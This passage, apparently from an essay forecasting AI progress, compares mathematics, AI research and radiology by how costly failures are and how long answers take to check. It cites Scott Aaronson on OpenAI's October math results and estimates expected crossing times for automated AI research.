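| Cost of a failed attempt | Computing time | Computing time, sometimes a lot | A missed illness or needless tests |
| Time to check an answer | Short if the proof is in Lean | Short for code, long for research ideas | Up to two years for a missed cancer |
| Cases AI can skip | Nearly all | Many | Very few |

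AI research is closer to mathematics than to radiology in most of these respects, so there is reason to expect a fairly fast crossing. It differs from mathematics mainly in how long it takes to check an answer. A computer can test whether code runs, but a lab may need a large and expensive experiment to learn whether an idea improves its best model. Research that depends on such experiments could remain slow even if AI had excellent ideas.

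In mathematics, too, AI's abilities can advance faster than their practical effects, even when no regulator is slowing adoption. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects some of the ideas to become useful once mathematicians understand them, unless people leave it to AI to understand and apply them as well. Narayanan could cite this as invention without diffusion, and Aschenbrenner could reply that AI might soon do the remaining work too.

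A forecast of AI research needs to multiply the 50% probability of a capability limit in the lagging field by the chance that research requires the same missing ability. If that chance is 30%, the ten-year crossing time applies with a probability of only 15%, and if the alternative is three years, the expected crossing time is about four years. If the chance is 80%, the expected time is nearly six years. To narrow this range, a forecaster would need to know exactly what AI in the lagging field could not do, and then test research agents for the same weakness.
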